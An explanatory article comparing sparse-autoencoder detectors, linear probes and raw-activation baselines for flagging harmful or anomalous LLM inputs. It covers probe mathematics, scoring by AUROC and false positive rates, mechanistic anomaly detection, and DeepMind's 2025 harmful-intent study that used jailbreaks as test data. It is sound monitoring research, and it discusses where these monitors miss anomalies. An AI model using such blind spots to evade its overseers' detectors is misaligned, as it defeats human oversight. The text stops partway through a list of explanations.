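# Sparse autoencoder anomaly detectors compared with linear probes and raw-activation baselines

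## The detectors being compared and how they are scored

An activation-based anomaly detector is a small program that runs alongside a neural network. It reads the numbers the network computes on the way to an output and raises an alarm when they look harmful or out of the ordinary. The detector adds little computation, because the network computes these numbers anyway, and it can pick up information that never reaches the visible output. Its builder can feed the numbers straight into a classifier or first pass them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses them as a short list of active features, many of which a person can recognise and name.

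Named features make an alarm easier to explain, but whether they also make it more accurate is disputed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that SAE-based classifiers did worse than plain ones at detecting harmful intent. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAE features performed about as well as raw activations in detectors trained without harmful examples.

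### Activations and sparse codes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation for each token. Most of the detectors compared here read the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. This vector has about 4,096 entries in several of the models Chen and colleagues studied. A single entry rarely means much by itself because the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, each as a different direction in the vector space.

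An SAE tries to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give in *Jumping Ahead*, with the symbols slightly simplified:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E produces one number for each feature, or latent, and the function f sets most of those numbers to zero. The resulting list z is called the sparse code. Each column of D is the direction in activation space for one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The output x̂, called the reconstruction, is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where the only latents that contribute are the active ones, those with nonzero values.

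Training needs no labels. It adjusts E, D, b and c over a large stock of activations to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use too many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce the sparsity:

- **L1 penalty.** Here f is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S(z) is the sum of all the strengths. This is easy to optimise, but the penalty falls on the size of the strengths as well as on their number, so it shrinks the latents that ought to be active.
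- **TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. The number of active latents is then fixed in advance, and the loss needs no penalty term.
- **JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues give every latent its own threshold. A value below the threshold becomes zero and a value above it passes through unchanged, while S(z) counts the active latents. A count jumps instead of changing smoothly, so training relies on an approximate gradient near each threshold.

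For the models with 4,096 activation entries, Chen and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which about 100 are active on a typical input. The sparse code is four times as long as the activation, and more than 99% of its entries are zero. Larger SAEs are common. One in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) has roughly 131,000 latents, with 114 active on average, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Few practitioners need to train their own SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides trained SAEs for the open Gemma 3 models, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists them as having about 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

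### Four kinds of detector

What a detector reads is one design decision. What it learns from is another, and it matters at least as much. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of both normal and bad inputs. A one-class detector sees normal data alone and scores how atypical a new input is. Crossing the two decisions gives four kinds:

| | Reads the raw activation | Reads the sparse code |
|---|---|---|
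| **Learns from labelled normal and bad examples** | Linear probe (dense probe) | k-sparse probe |
| **Learns from normal data alone** | Mahalanobis distance; Gaussian mixture model | Distance from typical latent strengths; count of latents never active on normal data |

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability:

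p(bad | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training chooses w and b so that p is near 1 on the bad examples and near 0 on the normal ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The vector w defines a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it. The probe is called "dense" because all 4,096 entries receive a weight.

A k-sparse probe applies the same formula to only k latents of the sparse code. To choose them, Kantamneni and colleagues averaged each latent's strength over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, and kept the k latents whose two averages differed most. They then fit a logistic regression to those latents, with an L1 penalty on the weights. They used k = 16 when they wanted a probe that a person could read in full, and k = 128 when they wanted accuracy.

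Without bad examples there is nothing to separate, so a one-class detector needs a description of normality instead. The simplest treats normal activations as a single bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix C, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation from that cloud is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its spread in normal data. If a new activation lies 3 units from the mean along a direction in which normal data have a standard deviation of 3, its distance is 1, which is unremarkable. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 3 units give a distance of 6. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used this score to flag untruthful answers, but they applied it to the outputs of probes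 at every layer, not to the activations.

The formula is harder to apply to sparse codes. A covariance matrix for 16,384 latents has about 134 million distinct entries, compared with about 8 million for a raw activation of 4,096 dimensions, and many latents are active too rarely to estimate their entries well. One workaround is to treat the latents as independent and use only their individual variances. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried this and an even simpler score, the number of latents active on the new input that were never active on the normal data.

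A single cloud is a crude picture of normal text, which includes computer code, recipes and small talk. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the data as m overlapping clouds, each with its own mean, covariance and share π of the data:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + πₘ N(x; μₘ, Cₘ)

Here N is the Gaussian density. The anomaly score is −log p(x), which is high where normal data are rare. With m = 1, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so this detector and the Mahalanobis detector rank all inputs identically.

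Labelled and one-class detectors also fail differently. A probe can miss a kind of attack that its training examples did not include. A one-class detector might catch the new attack, but it measures how unusual an input is, not how harmful. Chen and colleagues warn that harmless inputs can also receive high anomaly scores if they come from a domain with little coverage in the normal data.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

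Some of the one-class work aims not just to spot strange inputs but also to detect when a model reaches a normal output through an unusual internal process. Paul Christiano described this aim in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting at what a model internally represents as true.) His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but on some inputs it may predict the same picture because a thief is going to tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging the tampering case given only a trusted set of normal ones, with no examples of tampering and no need for a person to understand the process behind the prediction.

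This differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model may process an innocuous-looking input abnormally and an odd-looking one in the usual way. Christiano wanted a formal account of the "normal reason" for an output and acknowledged that ARC did not yet have one. Experiments so far mostly use a simpler substitute. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, hypothesize that an abnormal process produces statistically unusual activations, so they can test for one with a Mahalanobis distance. The hypothesis could fail because a changed process might barely disturb the activations, or because a change of topic might disturb them a great deal.

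### Scoring a detector

All four kinds of detector give each input a score, and an operator has to pick the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Researchers usually want to compare detectors before a threshold has been chosen. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs falsely flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1.0 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

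The other common measure, TPR at 5% FPR (true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate), is the share of anomalies a detector catches when its threshold is fixed so that 5% of normal inputs trigger a false alarm. A detector can score well on AUROC but much worse on this measure. On Meta's LLaMA3-8B, one of Chen and colleagues' one-class detectors reaches an AUROC of 0.937 but catches only 45.7% of the anomalies at 5% FPR.

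Neither number takes account of how rare anomalies are. Suppose that detector screens a million inputs and one in every 1,000 is anomalous:

- Of the 1,000 anomalies it catches 457.
- Of the 999,000 normal inputs it flags 5%, or 49,950.
- Of the 50,407 alarms in total, 457 are real. That is 0.9%, or about one alarm in 110.

In general, if a fraction r of inputs is anomalous, the share of alarms that are real is

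r · TPR / ( r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR )

With r this small, the false positive rate (FPR) mostly determines what fraction of alarms are real. A detector that caught all 1,000 anomalies at the same 5% FPR would still be wrong in 98% of its alarms. For at least half the alarms to be real, the FPR must fall to about 0.1%, even with every anomaly caught. AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low FPRs because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use.

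How much these false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm blocks a user, 50,000 false alarms per million inputs are intolerable. If each alarm sends the input to a slower, more careful check, the detector is still useful, because only a twentieth of the inputs need that check and anomalies are about nine times as common among them as in the full set.

Mallen and colleagues point out that the threshold for a one-class detector should depend on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. They add that it may be hard to set when the trusted data contain only easy questions but the detector must also accept honest answers to hard ones. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs. If all of a detector's scores rise by a similar amount on new material, its AUROC stays the same even though a fixed threshold would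 produce more false alarms.

### What a fair comparison needs

Raw and sparse detectors often differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC, a gap that an uneven set-up could produce. Both detectors should therefore use the same layer, since some layers carry much more of the relevant information than others. They should also use the same tokens. If the sparse probe uses a summary of the whole text and the dense probe uses only the last token, the result doesn't show whether the difference comes from the features or the choice of tokens. Both should also be trained on the same examples, which for one-class detectors means the same normal data.

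Equal tuning is harder to arrange, because using an SAE means choosing its width, its sparsity, and the number of latents in the probe (k). Anyone who tries dozens of combinations and reports the one that does best on the test set will find a winner by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison to guard against this. They tried ten settings for every type of probe, picked the best method on validation data, and only then looked at its test score. They ran this selection once with five conventional methods and once with SAE probes added, to see whether the addition raised the final score. They acknowledge that test data still influenced the selection somewhat, because they had used average test scores to decide which SAEs and which values of k to include.

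The same rule is stricter for one-class detectors. If a researcher uses labelled anomalies to choose the layer or the number of clusters, the detector has still learned slightly from bad examples. Chen and colleagues chose mid-to-late layers without looking at the detection scores.

The last requirement is a test set from a new source, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Harmful and harmless examples often come from different collections, which may also differ in punctuation or length. A probe that has learned to rely on those differences will pass a test drawn from the same two collections but fail in use. Smith and colleagues therefore tested on different datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) kept out of the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of some test texts and swapped historical figures for cartoon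 characters in others. Selection by validation score is unreliable on such tests because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues skipped that step and compared one logistic regression on raw activations with one SAE probe.

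## What changing to a sparse basis can and cannot do for a detector

Some limits on what an SAE can add to a detector follow from the definition of an SAE alone. These limits are deduced for simplified detectors rather than measured, but they narrow down where a measured gain could come from.

### A ceiling on information

The encoder computes the sparse code z = f(Ex + b) from the activation x alone. For any detector g that reads z, g(f(Ex + b)) is a detector that reads x and gives every input the same score as g. The best possible raw-activation detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible sparse-code detector. More generally, by the data processing inequality, the code carries at most as much information about any label, such as "harmful", as the activation does.

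In practice the code usually contains less information than the activations, because f sets most of the code's entries to zero. Smith and colleagues estimated the loss by training one linear probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. On test data from the training distribution, the probe on reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower in AUROC. On out-of-distribution data it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after they fine-tuned the SAE on chat data. A linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the code, since w·(Dz + c) = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c, so these figures are also relevant to probes on the code.

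The ceiling applies only to the best possible detector, which nobody has. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary, a single Gaussian can only describe an elliptical cloud, and both learn from limited data. A simple detector may therefore do better on a representation that holds less information if what remains is easier for it to use.

### Linear probes on pre-activations

Before f removes anything, the encoder computes the vector Ex + b, whose entries are called pre-activations. A linear probe that gives them weights v has the score

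v·(Ex + b) = (Eᵀv)·x + v·b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the raw activation, with weights w = Eᵀv and a constant that the probe's bias term absorbs. If the rows of E (there might be 16,384) span all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, every raw probe w also has at least one matching v, so the two kinds of probe can draw exactly the same boundaries.

Training may still produce different boundaries, because the penalty on large weights now applies to v instead of w. Many choices of v give the same w. With a squared (L2) penalty, the smallest penalty among them is wᵀ(EᵀE)⁻¹w, compared with ‖w‖² for a raw probe. The penalty is therefore small for directions that many encoder rows point along and large for directions that few do. An L1 penalty instead favours directions that can be built from a handful of rows. Either effect matters most when labelled examples are scarce.

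In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) came close to testing this equivalence on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they classified film reviews as positive or negative, probes on the last token's pre-activations were competitive with probes on its raw activation. They also saw no difference in performance between L1 and L2 penalties. Their set-up was not exactly equivalent because they kept only the pre-activations that differed most between the two classes, typically 1,000 out of about 512,000, which confines w to the span of the corresponding encoder rows.

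At a single token, a sparse-code probe can beat a raw linear probe only through the nonlinearity f or a helpful bias in training. Pooling over several tokens could also help, because taking each latent's maximum over a text is nonlinear.

### What the nonlinearity can add

Suppose a model represents four concepts in an activation with two entries, and only one concept is active at a time. Concept A puts the activation at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). Inputs with A or C are harmful. A linear probe with weights (w₁, w₂) scores the harmful inputs w₁ and −w₁ and the harmless ones w₂ and −w₂, so its AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

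An SAE with one ReLU latent for each concept turns the activation into four numbers: max(x₁, 0), max(x₂, 0), max(−x₁, 0) and max(−x₂, 0). The latents for A and C add up to 1 on every harmful input and 0 on every harmless one, so a linear probe on the latents can classify every input correctly.

The sparse code still contains no more information than the raw activation, because the rule "x₁ is larger than x₂ in absolute value" separates the same inputs without an SAE. A linear probe on a sparse code is in effect a small neural network on the raw activation, with a first layer trained without labels. A fair comparison should therefore include nonlinear classifiers on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues included three among the conventional methods they tried: nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

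In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model packs many concepts into fewer dimensions, a boundary that is flat in the space of concepts need not be flat in the space of activations. In principle, a method that searches for the best sparse code for each input separately can recover the concepts. An SAE replaces that search with one fixed encoder, and they found that SAEs fail when test inputs combine familiar concepts in new ways. They trace the failure mainly to the dictionary, the set of directions the SAE has learned, rather than to the fixed encoder. The SAE's nonlinearity therefore helps only if those directions are right.

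### Which distances depend on the basis

One-class detectors need a different analysis because they have no labels to tell them which directions matter. Take the Mahalanobis distance first, and recode every activation as y = Ax + a, where A is an invertible matrix. The mean of the normal data becomes Aμ + a and the covariance becomes ACAᵀ. The new squared distance is

(A(x − μ))ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ (A(x − μ)) = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ C⁻¹ A⁻¹A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

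Every A cancels, so the distance is the same in every linear basis. The same result follows from whitening, which means multiplying the data by C^(−1/2). As *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes, whitening turns the squared Mahalanobis distance into an ordinary squared Euclidean distance. Whitened data have the same spread in every direction, so two linear recodings of the same data can differ after whitening only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves distances unchanged.

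Other scores lack this property. Suppose normal data are centred at the origin, with variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and compare the points (10, 0) and (0, 4). Their Euclidean distances from the centre are 10 and 4. Their Mahalanobis distances are 10/10 = 1 and 4/1 = 4, which reverses the ranking. The table gives the two points' scores, in that order, after two changes of coordinates.

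| Coordinates | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance, individual variances only | Mahalanobis distance, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| First coordinate divided by 10 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Axes rotated by 45° | 10 and 4 | 1.41 and 0.56 | 1 and 4 |

Dividing the first coordinate by 10 reverses the Euclidean ranking. Rotation reverses the ranking of the version that uses individual variances (diagonal covariance), because both axes then have variance 50.5 and that version ignores the strong correlation between them. The number of nonzero entries also depends on the basis. The point (10, 0) has one, but the rotation turns it into (7.07, 7.07), which has two.

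Euclidean distance does not rescale directions by their variance. *SSD* (2021) shows that, for two collections of small photographs, the directions with the highest variance dominated the Euclidean distance but were the worst at telling the collections apart. If a Euclidean detector improves after switching to SAE features, some of the improvement may come from a rescaling that the covariance matrix would have provided without an SAE.

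A result from Chen and colleagues fits this reading. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre averaged an AUROC of 0.692 on the raw activations of five models and 0.806 on their sparse codes. The sparse version also lacked a training step that the raw version had, so the change of basis may not account for the whole gain. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.893, higher than both.

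Some baselines in published comparisons depend on the basis more than the algebra suggests. Chen and colleagues add a small constant λ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it, for numerical stability. As a result, rescaling the activations changes the distance, although rotating them does not. Their Gaussian mixture uses diagonal covariances, so a rotation can change its scores. Either choice might slightly shift a close comparison.

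### Why a nonlinear recoding can reorder anomalies

An SAE is not an invertible linear map, so the cancellation above doesn't extend to the sparse code, and a nonlinear recoding can make a Mahalanobis detector better or worse. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves detection without an SAE by scaling every feature vector to length 1. It traces part of the uneven record of Mahalanobis detectors on images to differences in the vectors' lengths.

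Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem goes deeper than a poor fit. Even a detector that knows the exact density p of the normal data can change its mind about which of two points is stranger after an invertible recoding y = h(x). In one dimension the density after recoding is

p(y) = p(x) / |h′(x)|

The density falls where the map h stretches the space and rises where h squeezes it. If h is linear, its derivative h′ is constant and the points keep their ranking by density, but a nonlinear h may change that ranking. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the smaller value looks more anomalous. If we record y = x³ instead, the density becomes 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is about 6.7 for the smaller value and 0.74 for the larger, so the larger value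 now looks more anomalous. The ranking reverses even though y carries the same information as x, which can be recovered by taking the cube root.

Labels remove this ambiguity. Le Lan and Dinh observe that a perfect classifier on x becomes a perfect classifier on the recoded data y if it first undoes the recoding. With unlimited labelled examples and a flexible enough classifier, the choice of basis should therefore not affect a detector's performance, but it affects a density-based one-class detector however much data there is, because the basis is part of the definition of "unusual". So a failure of sparse codes in labelled probes would not settle how they perform in one-class detectors.

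### A case where the sparse code helps

Sparse codes have an advantage when each feature is common but their combination is rare. Suppose half of the normal activations lie at (t, 0) and half at (0, t), with t spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that they form an L shape along the two axes. The point (1, 1) is anomalous because it has both features, each in an ordinary amount, while normal inputs have only one.

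A single Gaussian fitted to the L has mean (0.5, 0.5), variance 5/12 in each coordinate, and covariance −1/4 between the coordinates. Its variance is therefore 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6 along the direction (1, 1) and 5/12 + 1/4 = 2/3 along (1, −1).

- The odd point (1, 1) differs from the mean by (0.5, 0.5), which lies wholly along the first diagonal and has squared length 0.5. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 ÷ 1/6 = 3.
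- The normal point (2, 0) differs from the mean by (1.5, −0.5), with squared lengths 0.5 along the first diagonal and 2 along the second. Its squared distance is 0.5 ÷ 1/6 + 2 ÷ 2/3 = 6.

The Gaussian scores the normal point as twice as anomalous as (1, 1). A normal point's squared distance is 3.75t² − 6t + 3, which exceeds 3 whenever t is above 1.6. A fifth of normal inputs therefore score as more anomalous than (1, 1), so any threshold with a 5% false positive rate would miss it.

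If an SAE has one latent for each axis, normal inputs activate one latent and (1, 1) activates two, so counting active latents separates them perfectly.

A different detector on the raw activations would also have caught (1, 1). The normal points nearest to it are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), about 1 away. With 1,000 normal examples, neighbours on each arm of the L are about 0.004 apart on average, so a new normal point almost always has a neighbour within a few hundredths. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore flags (1, 1) and accepts (2, 0). A Gaussian mixture with one thin cluster along each axis would do the same. The single Gaussian failed because it had the wrong shape, and the SAE was one of several ways to correct that.

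In two dimensions, the corrections are all easy to make. In 4,096 dimensions, a nearest-neighbour detector may need far more normal data before its distances are informative, and a sparse code could reduce that need. Chen and colleagues prove a result in this direction for a detector that scores only the latents most often active on safe data. With the SAE held fixed, the number of safe examples sufficient to identify those latents grows with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. They add that the proof does not establish whether unsafe inputs will look different from safe ones on those latents, which depends on the unsafe inputs.

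### Anomalies outside the dictionary

In the opposite case, the SAE cannot represent the anomaly. For example, if activations have three entries and the SAE's two latents read only the first two, a normal activation (1, 0, 0) and an anomalous one (1, 0, 3) both get the code (1, 0). Any detector that uses only the code gives them the same score. The SAE reconstructs both as (1, 0, 0), so the difference appears only in the reconstruction error, which is 0 for the normal activation and 3 for the anomalous one.

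In an SAE with thousands of encoder rows, almost every direction overlaps with at least one row, but a large anomaly can still barely change the code if each overlap is small. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions overlaps with a given encoder row by about 1/64 of its length. If the rows have length 1, an anomaly of size 3 along such a direction changes a typical pre-activation by about 0.05. Most latents that were off stay off because this change is too small to push them over their thresholds, and the strengths of the active latents change only slightly.

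A raw-activation detector can still pick up the anomaly. If normal data have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the third entry, the anomaly sits at a Mahalanobis distance of 30. One remedy for an SAE detector is to score the reconstruction error, as one of Chen and colleagues' detectors does. That brings the raw activation back into the detector and gives up part of the reason for using an SAE, since the error is the part of the activation that the named latents failed to capture. A high error might also come from harmless text that the SAE reconstructs badly.

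### The few-concepts hypothesis

The main argument for using sparse codes in detectors trained on labelled data is that they may generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that a basis of interpretable concepts would give probes a "useful inductive bias" in difficult conditions, such as when data is scarce or examples are mislabelled. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few latents to generalise better to new kinds of data. They divide what a probe can learn into three kinds of pattern: noise, which occurs only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training distribution but not beyond it; and true signal, which holds everywhere.

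The case for a sparse basis is clearest when most inputs are noise. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression with an L2 penalty makes the same predictions however its inputs are rotated, so it cannot benefit from a basis in which one coordinate gives the answer. In the worst case, the number of examples any rotation-invariant method needs grows at least linearly with the number of inputs, even when only one input matters. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty is not rotation-invariant, and the number of examples it needs grows logarithmically with the number of inputs.

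In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and a single relevant feature, L1 regularization still gave a very low error with 1,000 features, while the error with L2 regularization rapidly approached 50%. With L1, the number of training examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so a wide code requires few extra examples. Going from 4,096 inputs to 16,384 raises the logarithm by only a sixth. This requires the relevant concepts to be individual entries of the code, or close to it, which SAEs are supposed to provide.

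But Ng's theorems assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so they cover noise and not spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues note that noise is easy to ignore given enough data. To conclude that few-latent probes will do better on new distributions takes a longer argument:

1. The label is a simple function of a few concepts. For harmful intent these might include danger, violence and the phrasing typical of jailbreaks.
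2. The SAE has a clean latent, or a small group of latents, for each of them. If one is missing, the probe has to approximate it with others.
3. Training selects those latents and leaves out the ones that track accidents of the dataset.
4. The selected latents still respond to the same concepts in new data.
5. A dense probe uses its extra freedom to pick up subtle spurious correlations.

The usual selection rule keeps the latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, so it can include latents that correlate with the label only by accident. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe on eight latents to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One of the latents was for mentions of living rooms, but another was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. When they kept only the latent that a language model judged most relevant, AUROC on altered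 test texts rose by 0.024.

The assumption that a few concepts suffice matters even more. Suppose harmful inputs differ from harmless ones in 400 independent cues, each shifted by only 0.2 standard deviations. One cue gives an AUROC of 0.56, the sum of 16 gives 0.71, the sum of 128 gives 0.95 and the sum of all 400 gives 0.998. A 16-latent probe would do much worse than a dense probe even if the SAE had isolated every cue perfectly. It may also be impossible to find the right cues. *Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* describes problems in which examples are so few and correlations so weak that nobody can confidently say whether any single feature is relevant. Spreading weight over many cues also means that the probe loses little if one cue stops working on new data, which counts against the idea that dense probes are fragile.

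In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the hypothesis under test is that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of reasonable concepts, and is not really about SAEs. He found the conceptual arguments for it "somewhat weak" and wrote that, even with a perfect dictionary, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. This limits what a negative result can show. If sparse probes do worse on new data, the dictionary may be poor, or the concept may not reduce to a few parts. Smith and colleagues considered both explanations for their own result.

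A researcher can test the hypothesis by training a k-sparse probe and a dense probe on the same examples until both do well on familiar data, then evaluating both on data from a new source. If the hypothesis is right, the sparse probe should lose less accuracy than the dense one.

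## Google DeepMind's 2025 test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tested SAEs on prompts with harmful intent and published the results in March 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs but could not easily tell how good its SAEs were, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. It therefore compared SAEs with well-built baselines on a practical task that makes no reference to interpretability. The task was to detect harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds, where the team expected SAEs to have an edge.

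### The prompts

The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions. The probes used activations from layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. They had to detect whether the user's intent was harmful, regardless of whether the model would comply, so a harmful request was still labelled harmful when a jailbreak got past the model's safety training.

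The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. When Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE latents that best separated the two collections, they noticed that the collections also differed in format. For example, only Alpaca contained questions. They standardised the formatting so that no probe could exploit such differences.

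A probe could still have scored well by reacting to violent vocabulary, so the researchers added two kinds of hard cases. They attached jailbreaks to harmful requests, which makes the requests look less harmful. They also placed harmful-sounding text inside a harmless instruction, such as a request to count the words in the text. The alarming words remain, but the user isn't asking for anything dangerous.

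| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), an over-refusal benchmark (prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake), internal chat data |
| **Jailbreaks** | Four styles, mostly role-play | Two other styles |
| **Harmless instructions** | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for key words |
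| **Examples** | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

When Google DeepMind had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the out-of-distribution (OOD) test harder. The sources, jailbreaks and harmless instructions all differ between the training and OOD sets, so one cannot tell from an overall OOD score which change caused a probe to fail.

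### The results

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. Smith and colleagues had not expected SAE probes to beat it on prompts like the training data, because the dense probe is fitted directly to the labels, but they were surprised by how well it performed on the OOD prompts.

Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training set. The best came close to the dense probe in some cases, but only with an SAE given extra training on chat data.

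The researchers then allowed each probe between 2 and 50 latents. They chose the latents either by the usual difference in averages or by running an L1-penalised regression and then refitting the probe without the penalty. Both methods gave similar results. According to the post's summary, about 20 latents are needed to fit the training set, while according to its main text, five or more are enough to close most of the gap to the dense probe. Both can be true if five latents come close and the remaining improvement takes another 15 or so.

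The sparse probes were also nearly perfect on the validation data when they had enough latents. But they did worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution data, the opposite of what the few-concepts hypothesis predicts.

The summary calls the sparse probe's out-of-distribution (OOD) performance "distinctly worse", but the main text mentions a small remaining gap. Both descriptions can be fair when the dense baseline makes almost no errors, because a small drop in AUROC can then mean many times more errors. For example, a sparse probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would be only 0.019 below the dense probe's 0.999, but it would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in 20 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe.

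The choice of token probably does not explain the difference. Smith and colleagues tried using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn, and also tried taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, which was only slightly better. They suspect that the model gathers information about harmfulness at the end-of-turn token, so the other tokens would add little.

### Extra training on chat data

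The SAEs' training data might explain their poor results. The team had trained its original SAEs for this model on web-style text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies, so the SAEs might have lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in conversation.

To check this, the researchers trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones by briefly continuing their training on it. Both methods helped about equally. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, with the largest gains for SAEs that activate few latents at a time. The team used fine-tuned SAEs for its main results because fine-tuning took less compute.

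Several variations made no clear difference. In one, the researchers reset a share of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents all represented other concepts and could not adapt. In another, they added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, which should have helped if the SAEs had failed only because they had seen too few prompts of this kind. Smith and colleagues caution that their set-up may be too noisy to detect modest improvements and that a larger set of prompts might have revealed differences between the variants.

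### Probes on the reconstruction

A k-sparse probe can fail because the SAE has lost the relevant information or because the information is spread over more than k latents. Smith and colleagues' reconstruction probes can be used to distinguish these two causes. Each probe can use every latent at once, so the limit on k cannot explain any deficit in its performance.

The losses in AUROC, compared with a probe on the original activations, were:

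| SAE | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original SAE's loss was about 27 times as large on the out-of-distribution data as on the validation data. Subtracting 0.048 from the dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 gives about 0.95, which means roughly one pair in 20 is misranked. Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent.

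That is the most natural reading, but the results also fit a milder one. The SAE might preserve the signal that works on new data but weaken it relative to cues that work only on the training data, so a probe trained on reconstructions would rely on those cues instead. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would distinguish the two cases, because a score of 0.999 would show that the information had survived. Either way, the SAE made the useful signal harder for an ordinary training procedure to find.

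Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap for SAE probes overall, but it reduced the out-of-distribution (OOD) loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. It may therefore have helped more by concentrating the relevant information in fewer latents than by preserving more of it. The large improvement in single-latent probes is consistent with this.

### Four candidate explanations

Of the three kinds of pattern that Smith and colleagues distinguish, noise cannot be responsible for the failure, because it would have hurt the sparse probes on the validation data too, and there they were nearly perfect. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations, or less on the true signal, than the dense probe did. The authors suggest four possible reasons:

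1. Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not yield a good sparse probe.
2. It is a simple function of a few concepts, but the SAE has not learned those concepts cleanly.
3. Some of the relevant directions are missing from the dictionary, and the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
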